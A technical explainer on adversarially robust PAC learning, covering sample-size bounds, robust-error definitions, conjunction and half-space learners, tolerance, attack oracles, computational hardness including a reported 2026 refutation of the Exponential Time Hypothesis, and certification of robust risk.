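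These experiments show that more images helped the networks of the time, but not that the lower bound for Gaussians explains why. That bound assumes the learner knows nothing about θ beyond its distribution. Real images may have less noise, and a network's architecture can encode prior knowledge about them. Li and colleagues also later made networks more robust on the same CIFAR-10 images by using finer labels, so the number of images was not the only limit.

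### Why the worst-case bound still holds

A sample size that works for a whole class must be large enough for the hardest distribution. Linear classifiers through the origin in 10,000 dimensions have VC dimension 10,000, so on some distributions any learner needs on the order of 10,000/ε examples to reach risk ε, even without an adversary. Ignoring constants, that is a million examples for a risk of 1 percent.

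The Gaussian task needs one example for accuracy and about ten for robustness, both far below the worst case. As n grows, the required sample size is of order 1 for accuracy, √n (up to logarithms) for robustness, and n in the worst case. An adversary can increase the number of examples needed for an easy distribution without increasing the number needed for the hardest one.

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether on the order of n examples, which are enough to learn a half-space in n dimensions, would still be enough with an adversary at test time. The 2026 bounds show that this many are enough for every class of VC dimension n, provided the learner may return a predictor from outside the class.

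### When the true label may change

Those bounds use the corrupted-instance definition, under which a training example (x, y) determines the label the learner should give every point of U(x). *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the error-region definition, under which the predictor must match the true label of the perturbed point. The inputs are n-bit strings, and the adversary can flip up to r bits. Even an infinitely large sample can leave the true labels of nearby strings undetermined.

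Suppose the label is a copy of either the first bit or the second, and these two bits are equal in every input that can occur. Both targets then give every training example the same label, and predicting with either one gives zero standard risk. But an adversary can make the targets disagree by flipping the first bit, and the learner's prediction on the resulting string is wrong for one of them. The learner's robust risks for the two targets therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

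The same argument works for any class with two functions that agree on some string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, some flip must take us from a string z on which the functions agree to a neighbour on which they disagree. If every input is z, the examples never distinguish the functions, but the adversary can always change z to that neighbour.

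Robustness can require extra data even when the neighbour occurs naturally. Gourdeau and colleagues use a distribution that gives every string a positive probability but makes the informative ones so rare that a sample of polynomial size will probably miss them. They conclude that a class can be learned robustly for all distributions from polynomially many examples only if it is trivial, meaning it has at most two functions and these differ on every string, so one example identifies the target.

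This doesn't contradict the 2026 bounds, which concern a different risk. In the example with two equal bits, a predictor that copies a single bit has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, since the adversary can flip that bit. The bounds guarantee a risk close to the best in the class, so they aren't useful if the class contains only such predictors.

### Conjunctions and the threshold at log n

Even under the uniform distribution, meeting the error-region requirement can take a lot of extra data. A *monotone conjunction* outputs 1 exactly when all the bits in some chosen set are 1. Monotone conjunctions are one of the simplest classes in learning theory, but a long conjunction outputs 1 so rarely that a sample may contain no positive example.

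Suppose the target is one of two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bit in common, and an adversary can flip 10 bits. Each conjunction outputs 1 on about one string in a million. With probability 83 percent, both output 0 on every string in a sample of 100,000, so the learner can't tell which one is the target. On at least 59 percent of strings, the adversary can make the second conjunction output 1 while the first still outputs 0. Any prediction on the altered string is wrong for one of the two targets, so the learner's robust risk, averaged over targets and samples, is at least 0.83 × 0.59/2, or about 24 percent.

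Gourdeau proves that the number of examples must grow almost as fast as 4^r for large r. If r is log₂ n, then 4^r is n², but if r grows faster than log n, 4^r eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

Below this threshold, a standard rule called Find-S succeeds. It starts with the conjunction of all n bits and removes every bit that is 0 in some positive example. It never removes a bit that belongs to the target, so its predictor outputs 1 only where the target does. The reason it becomes robust depends on the target's length, as a case with n = 100 and r = 3 shows:

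- **At least 17 bits.** The adversary can reach a string that satisfies the target only if at most three of its bits are 0, which happens for at most 0.64 percent of inputs. Everywhere else, the target and the predictor both output 0 within the adversary's reach, so the robust risk is below 1 percent even without data.
- **At most 16 bits.** An example is positive and has a 0 in a given irrelevant bit with probability at least 2^(−17). After 1.2 million examples, Find-S has removed every irrelevant bit with 99 percent confidence, and its predictor equals the target.

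With four flips instead of three, the same calculation gives 4.8 million examples. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that polynomially many examples are enough for any r of order log n. Their proof also covers non-uniform distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.

The threshold is higher than log n for some classes. A *parity function* outputs whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits is odd, so flipping one of those bits always changes the true label. Yet Gourdeau shows that a learner can identify a parity exactly from polynomially many examples under the same kind of distribution. The learner's error region is then empty, so the adversary can flip all n bits without causing an error.

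### What standard conjunction learners do

Diochnos and colleagues ran Find-S on 100-bit strings with 7,232 uniformly distributed examples, enough to guarantee a standard risk of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence for any distribution. They repeated the experiment 500 times for each of 30 target lengths and measured the average number of bit flips an adversary needs.

For targets of up to eight bits, Find-S always identified the target exactly, so the adversary could never succeed. For targets of 20 bits or more, the sample almost never contained a positive example, and Find-S returned the conjunction of all 100 bits. The average standard risk was below 0.01 percent for every target length from 14 to 99, but the adversary could reach the error region by flipping only about half as many bits as the target contained, or about ten for a 20-bit target.

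A definition of robustness that counted only changed predictions would make Find-S look five times as robust as it is on a 20-bit target. An adversary needs about 50 flips on average to change the prediction of the 100-bit conjunction, because about half of the bits are 0.

Diochnos and colleagues also tested a local search that adds, removes and swaps bits to find a conjunction of at most eight bits. It too identified targets of up to eight bits exactly. For long targets, it returned an eight-bit conjunction, and an adversary could cause an error with about four bit flips. Both learners met the same accuracy goal, but the shorter conjunction was easier to attack.

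### Asking for labels near the examples

If the learner is missing the labels of perturbed points, it could ask for them. A *membership query* returns the true label of any string the learner chooses, and n such queries are enough to identify a monotone conjunction over n bits. The learner starts from the string of all 1s, which every monotone conjunction accepts, and sets each bit to 0 in turn while keeping the others at 1. The label changes exactly when the target conjunction contains that bit.

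Such queries can be meaningless in practice. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) cites a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang on handwritten characters, in which human labellers often could not make sense of the images the learner queried. *Local membership queries* avoid this by restricting queries to points close to a training example.

For conjunctions, this restriction removes the benefit. Gourdeau proves that a learner still needs at least order 2^r local queries under the uniform distribution. The string of all 1s differs from a typical example in about n/2 bits, so the learner can't query it, and if the target conjunction is long, nearly every string the learner can query has label 0.

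A *local equivalence query* is more powerful. The learner submits a predictor and a training example, and receives either confirmation that the predictor matches the target everywhere within some distance of the example, or a nearby string on which they differ. Gourdeau proves that if this distance is smaller than r, learning conjunctions for all distributions remains impossible. If it equals r, learning becomes possible for many classes.

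Find-S shows how large the gain can be. Suppose it makes one such query for each training example and repeats the query after every counterexample. Each counterexample is a string that the target accepts and the predictor rejects, so it removes at least one irrelevant bit from the predictor. With 100 bits, there can be at most 99 counterexamples. Removing irrelevant bits never creates a new disagreement near an earlier example, so the predictor is correct around all 7,232 examples after at most 7,232 + 99 queries. The counting argument for finite classes then guarantees a robust risk of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, for every distribution and every r.

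The learner therefore needs no more examples than it does for ordinary accuracy, but someone has to answer its queries, which for the bit strings here means comparing the predictor with the target on every string in a ball. For half-spaces with real-valued inputs, Gourdeau finds that no finite number of queries is enough in general, because the counterexamples can get closer and closer to the true boundary. Limiting the adversary's precision makes the number finite.

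### Does more data always help?

The lowest robust risk that any learner can reach never rises with more data, because a learner can ignore the extra examples. A particular rule's robust risk can still rise, as it does when interpolating rules, or nearest-neighbour rules with a fixed number of neighbours, are trained on noisy labels.

More data can also have almost no effect on robustness until the predictor suddenly becomes fully robust. Suppose the target has 20 bits and Find-S still has w irrelevant bits to remove. To reach the error region, an adversary must set all of the target's bits to 1 and make sure that at least one irrelevant bit is 0. This takes 10 + 2^(−w) flips on average, which is about 10 when w = 80 and 10.5 when w = 1. Removing 79 of the 80 irrelevant bits therefore raises the average by only half a flip. Removing the last one makes the predictor equal to the target, so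 no attack can succeed. About 19 million examples are enough to remove every irrelevant bit with 99 percent confidence, compared with the 7,232 that guarantee a standard risk of 1 percent.

In Schmidt and colleagues' image experiments, more data generally improved robustness. However, they reported the best result over several network sizes and training settings for each amount of data, so their results would not show if more images made the network less robust in some settings.

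## What must a robustness guarantee assume, and how can it be checked?

A robustness guarantee must specify the perturbation set, what counts as a robust error, the benchmark, the sample size and the computation allowed. A successful attack on a trained predictor proves that it is vulnerable, while a certificate proves that it is robust on a particular input. Certificates for enough fresh examples also give an upper bound on the predictor's robust risk, regardless of the learning rule that produced it.

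### What a guarantee must specify

A predictor that is robust to one perturbation set can fail completely on a slightly larger one. In Nakkiran's task with coordinates of +1 or −1, rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change of less than 1. But an adversary who can change each coordinate by 1.1 can flip every sign, and the rounding predictor is then wrong on every input.

Whether a class is robustly learnable can depend on how robust error is defined. Every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable under the corrupted-instance definition, but under the error-region definition only trivial classes are learnable for all distributions.

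A guarantee that a learner will match a benchmark does not ensure robustness if the benchmark itself is not robust. In Nakkiran's task, every linear predictor has robust risk above a positive constant, so a learner can match the best linear predictor without being robust.

If the required sample size may depend on the distribution, no fixed amount of data is enough for every distribution. The one-nearest-neighbour rule is r-consistent on separated data, but it fails at any given sample size, as the memorizing rule does, if the inputs are spread over enough distant points with arbitrary labels.

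A robustness guarantee that assumes unlimited computation may rely on an impractical method, such as exact binomial bagging, or on a learner that no program can implement. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) constructs classes that a program can learn in the ordinary sense but no program can learn robustly, even though they are robustly learnable if the learner may be any mathematical function.

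Even a single robust error can be impossible to check. Suppose an adversary can replace the number x with any pair (x, t), and a predictor outputs 1 on (x, t) if program number x halts after exactly t steps. A computer can find each label by running the program for t steps. But deciding whether the predictor outputs 1 anywhere in the perturbation set would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A finite perturbation set avoids this problem because a program can check every point.

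### Competing at a slightly larger radius

Nobody knows the exact radius at which a change to an image starts to matter. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, therefore relax the benchmark. With probability at least 1 − δ, they require that

robust risk of the output at radius r ≤ lowest robust risk in the class at radius (1 + γ)r + ε,

where γ > 0 is the *tolerance*. The definition of r-consistency has a similar slack.

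Tolerance makes it possible to prove a guarantee for *perturb-and-smooth*, a common heuristic. This heuristic moves each training input to a random nearby point, trains an ordinary learner on the result, and replaces each prediction with the majority prediction in a small ball around the input.

Without tolerance, this heuristic can fail on thresholds. Suppose half of the inputs lie at −1 and half at 1, with opposite labels, and the adversary can move an input by any distance below 1. Only a cutoff at exactly 0 classifies both groups correctly after every allowed move, and any other cutoff has a robust risk of one half. An ordinary learner trained on randomly moved inputs has zero probability of choosing 0.

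Now let r = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, so that the heuristic moves training inputs by up to 1. Any cutoff between −0.2 and 0.2 is robust at radius 0.8. Each example has a 5 percent chance of landing between −0.2 and 0, and the same chance of landing between 0 and 0.2. With 100 examples, the chance that at least one of these intervals contains no example is at most 1.2 percent. If both contain an example, ERM picks a robust cutoff, and smoothing does not change it.

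The number of examples this method needs grows with the dimension n of the inputs. In Euclidean space, the bound is the ordinary sample size multiplied by a constant and by (1 + 1/γ)ⁿ. For γ = 0.1, this last factor is 11 in one dimension and about 26 billion in ten.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, avoid this growth by running robust ERM once at the larger radius and then smoothing the result over balls of radius γr. If some hypothesis has zero robust risk at the larger radius, then up to logarithmic factors it is enough to have

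( d·(ln d + n·ln(1 + 1/γ)) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

examples. To see why smoothing helps, suppose the smoothed predictor errs at a point z within r of x. The original hypothesis must then err on at least half of the ball of radius γr around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))ⁿ of it. In two dimensions with γ = 0.1, the errors therefore fill at least 0.4 percent of the larger ball. One can choose a finite set of points that hits every error region this large, so the larger ball behaves like a finite perturbation set, whose size affects the bound only through its logarithm.

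After smoothing, isolated errors no longer matter. In the class with three inputs on which proper learners fail, each hypothesis outputs minus at a single point, and smoothing turns all three into the robust predictor that always outputs plus. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that without smoothing, proper learners can still fail despite tolerance on a class of VC dimension 1, even when the perturbation sets are Euclidean balls.

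Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the ordinary sample size without tolerance, so the remaining advantage of tolerance is simplicity. With tolerance, one call to robust ERM is enough, whereas without it some classes need on the order of d* calls. Each prediction with tolerance does require a vote over a ball, but a random sample of points can approximate that vote.

Tolerance can also reduce the number of labels needed. Ashtiani and colleagues use unlabelled inputs to list candidate hypotheses and labelled examples to choose among them. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed depends on how many inputs the class can label in every possible way while giving each input's whole perturbation set the same label. For polynomial classifiers of degree 30 on [0, 1] and a radius of 0.1, the class can label at most 5 inputs this way because their perturbation sets must not overlap, even though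 its VC dimension is 31.

The relaxed benchmark can be much worse than the original one. In the example with inputs at −1 and 1, the cutoff at 0 has zero robust risk at radius 1, where the adversary can move inputs by less than 1. At any larger radius, the adversary can move both kinds of input to the same point, so the lowest robust risk is one half. A tolerant guarantee at radius 1 therefore permits a robust risk of one half, even though the cutoff at 0 achieves zero.

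### Most perturbations instead of all

Probabilistic robustness requires a predictor to withstand most perturbations of an input instead of every one. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) measures it as the share of random perturbations that leave the output unchanged. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives theoretical examples in which learning this kind of robustness takes no more data than ERM, while adversarial robustness can require arbitrarily many samples.

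This requirement is reasonable for sensor noise but offers little protection against an attacker. For example, an adversary always fools the grid classifier g_1000, even though it withstands nearly all random shifts.

In high dimension, the gap appears even for a flat decision boundary. Suppose an input with 3,072 coordinates lies at distance 1 from the boundary. A random perturbation of length 10 typically moves it only about 10/√3072, or 0.18, towards or away from the boundary. The chance of crossing is below one in ten million, whereas an adversary can cross with a perturbation of length just over 1.

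Probabilistic robustness is easy to check by sampling, though. If 3,000 random perturbations of an input all leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of all perturbations of that input change the prediction.

### Learning from an attack procedure

Some perturbation sets, such as all images that a person can't tell apart from the original, have no convenient formula. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) lets the learner use an attack procedure instead. A *perfect attack oracle* receives a predictor and a labelled example, and either confirms that the predictor is correct on the whole perturbation set or returns a perturbation that the predictor gets wrong.

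The learner can pass each perturbation the oracle returns, with its correct label, to an online learner, which updates its predictor after every mistake. If the online learner makes at most L mistakes, at most L attacks can succeed. Therefore, (L + 1)·m oracle calls are enough to find a predictor that is correct on every perturbation of all m training examples.

The smallest possible L for a class is its *Littlestone dimension*. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle, for every perturbation set, if and only if this dimension is finite, which is a stronger condition than a finite VC dimension. Thresholds with 1,024 possible cutoffs have Littlestone dimension 10, because each mistake can halve the number of remaining cutoffs. With real-valued cutoffs, the halving can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite even though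 the VC dimension d is 1. Even thresholds can therefore be unlearnable when the perturbation set is unknown.

Real attack procedures are imperfect and can miss errors. If an imperfect procedure doesn't change over time, Montasser and colleagues can still guarantee a low error rate against its future attacks, but not against those of a better attacker.

They also consider a predictor that faces a real attacker and updates whenever an attack succeeds and the true label becomes known. If the class has 1,000 hypotheses and one of them is fully robust, a majority vote over the hypotheses not yet ruled out can be fooled at most nine times, because each successful attack rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

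### When there is enough data but too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that a learner can solve robustly from few examples, but probably not in a reasonable time. Inputs with either label look almost like samples from a Gaussian distribution, but in a hidden subspace the two labels follow well-separated distributions whose low-order moments match those of a Gaussian. A learner that can search exhaustively needs only a number of examples polynomial in the dimension to find a predictor that withstands large perturbations. A linear separator is accurate and easy to find, but it is not robust.

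The hardness result holds in the *statistical query model*, where the learner chooses functions of the input and label and receives their averages, each with an error of at most τ, instead of seeing individual examples. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries, so 1,000 queries with τ = 0.01 correspond to roughly 10 million examples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent all fit this model.

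For the hidden-subspace task, every robust learner in this model needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of the dimension. This holds even if the perturbations are arbitrarily small and the answers are exponentially precise. Roughly, the learner gets almost no information from a query unless it happens to concern the right subspace.

This theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only learners that use statistical queries, which excludes nearest-neighbour rules. Bubeck and colleagues expect these rules to need exponentially many examples on this task but have not proved it. They also note that every known problem that is exponentially hard for statistical queries but has a fast algorithm involves linear equations over finite fields. I would be surprised if anyone found a fast robust learner for this task.

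In one of Nakkiran's examples, robust prediction is itself computationally hard. Let z be a random string of n bits, and let g be a function of z that no fast algorithm can predict noticeably better than by guessing. The input is the number 0.1·g(z) followed by z, and the label is g(z). Reading the first number gives perfect standard accuracy. But an adversary who can change each number by 0.1 can always set the first one to 0, and the predictor must then compute g from z. Rounding the bits and computing g gives a robust predictor, but any fast predictor has a robust risk of nearly one half or more.

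Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature. A milder version uses a function that is hard only for neural networks of a given size. Such a function would leave every network of that size vulnerable, no matter how much data it had or how well training worked.

Simple classes can also force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the task where each coordinate equals the label with probability 0.51, a linear predictor that uses one coordinate is right 51 percent of the time, and changes of 0.5 can't alter its prediction. Adding up 101 coordinates raises standard accuracy to 58 percent but lowers robust accuracy to about one in a million.

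### Half-spaces and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Half-spaces are a more natural test of whether robust learning is computationally hard. An adversary with radius r succeeds exactly on the inputs that a half-space misclassifies or that lie within r of its boundary, up to ties on the boundary. If some half-space has zero robust risk, robust learning can be done in polynomial time.

The agnostic case is harder, so *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) allows a small tolerance in the radius and a robust risk slightly above the best possible, for instance by a factor of 1.1.

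Suppose inputs have Euclidean length at most 1. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random training example that an online learner's current half-space gets wrong, and gives it to the learner. On examples that some half-space separates with margin r, the learner makes at most order 1/r² mistakes. The algorithm succeeds if its random picks avoid the examples that the best half-space also gets wrong. This happens with probability exponentially small in 1/r², so the algorithm restarts about 2^(O(1/r²)) times and keeps the best result. If the adversary can change each of the n coordinates by up to r, the learner can make log n times as many mistakes, and the running time grows to n^(O(1/r²)).

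Diakonikolas and colleagues also argued that proper learners could not be much faster. In *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) assumed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables N. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables or their negations. The 2020 paper assumed Gap-ETH, which extends this to the easier task of telling satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable.

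In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(N·log log N/√(log N))), up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Gap-ETH is also false, because an algorithm that decides satisfiability exactly also solves the gap version.

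| Limit on proper learners of half-spaces | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| None finds the best half-space in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/r | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| None comes within a constant factor of the lowest robust risk in such a time | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| None finds the best half-space in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, times any function of 1/r | No comparably fast algorithm finds cliques of size k | Stands, but ETH was one reason to believe the assumption |
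| Euclidean attacks: a constant factor takes time of nearly 2^(1/r²) | ETH | Support lost |
| Attacks on every coordinate: a factor of 1.5 takes time of about n^(1/r²) | Gap-ETH | Support lost |

RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with one-sided error. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all connected to each other.

The Euclidean bound could still hold, because its proof needs only that the gap version of 3-SAT takes at least 2^(N^0.999) time, and similarly for exponents closer to 1. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't contradict this, because its time bound is larger when N is large enough. But ETH was the reason to believe this weaker assumption, so the assumption now needs other evidence.

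The refutation doesn't provide a faster way to learn half-spaces, because the proofs only turn a fast learner into a fast 3-SAT algorithm. It also has no practical effect on 3-SAT. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

### Why surviving attacks is not enough

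A successful attack proves that a predictor makes a robust error on that input, but when an attack fails, another might still succeed. The share of test inputs on which known attacks succeed is therefore only a lower bound on the predictor's robust error on the test set. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a long series of heuristic defences that stronger or adaptive attacks later broke.

The classifier g_1000 shows that a weak attack can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. An attack that tries 100 random shifts of each input finds an error on only about 10 percent of inputs, which suggests a robust accuracy of about 90 percent when the true value is 0. A gradient attack does even worse because the classifier's output is constant almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction.

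### Certifying a radius

A *certificate* proves that a predictor gives the same label everywhere within some distance of an input. One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the score can change. A score f has *Lipschitz constant* at most L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If the score at x is s, an adversary must change it by at least |s| to reach zero, which requires moving x by at least |s|/L. The prediction is therefore the same at every point closer to x than |s|/L.

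A robustness certificate must include its distance measure, because the certified radius depends on it. Suppose f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. Its Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. At the input (2, 1) the score is 5, so the certified radius is 5/5 = 1. If the adversary can instead change each coordinate by up to r, the score can fall by (3 + 4)r, as in Nakkiran's formula for linear predictors, and the certified radius is 5/7, or about 0.71.

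For a ReLU network, L is at most the product of the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. If a network has two layers with factors of 2 and 3, L is at most 6, so a score of 1.2 certifies a radius of 1.2/6 = 0.2.

This product can greatly overestimate L, so a small certified radius is not evidence that a network is vulnerable. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(10x), and its output is the first neuron minus 0.9 times the second. For positive x, the output is x. But the layers have factors of about 14.1 and 1.35, so the bound on L is about 19. At x = 1.2, this bound certifies a radius of only 0.063, although the nearest point where the output is zero is 1.2 away.

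Smoothing can provide certificates for predictors whose own Lipschitz constant is unknown or infinite. Ashtiani and colleagues describe it as a popular way to build certifiably robust classifiers. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of an input and returns the majority label. If that label has probability p, moving the input by less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) cannot change it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is 1.16. In practice, one has to estimate p from random samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

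A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within a given radius of x, so a constant predictor has one at every radius. To rule out a robust error, one must also know that the prediction at x is correct.

### From certified examples to robust risk

To bound robust risk, one can test the predictor on examples drawn from the same distribution but not used in training. An example passes if the predictor labels it correctly and a certificate proves that the label stays the same across the example's whole perturbation set. Every example with a robust error fails this test, so the robust risk is at most q, the probability that a new example fails.

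Suppose 10,000 examples all pass. If q were above 0.03 percent, the chance of them all passing would be below 0.9997^10,000, or about 5 percent. The robust risk is therefore at most about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. If 200 examples fail instead, an exact binomial calculation gives a bound of about 2.25 percent.

Attacks and certificates together give a range for the robust error. Suppose that, of 10,000 test examples, attacks break 300, certificates cover 9,000 that the classifier labels correctly, and 700 remain undecided. The robust error on the sample is then between 3 and 10 percent. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 1.4 percentage points on each side for sampling error, so the robust risk is between 1.6 and 11.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. More test examples would shrink this margin, but only better attacks or certificates can resolve the 700 undecided cases.

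The confidence level also assumes that nobody used the test examples to choose the predictor. If someone tests 1,000 predictors on the same 10,000 examples and keeps one that passes on all of them, the bound rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.1 percent.

These bounds hold only for the tested distribution and perturbation set. If 1 percent of future inputs come from a new source, the bound of 0.03 percent rises to about 1.03 percent, because the predictor could fail on all of those inputs. A certificate for small Euclidean changes doesn't cover a slight rotation of an image, which can change many pixels by large amounts. If the true label can change within the perturbation set, the test doesn't bound error-region risk, because it compares every prediction with the label of the original input.
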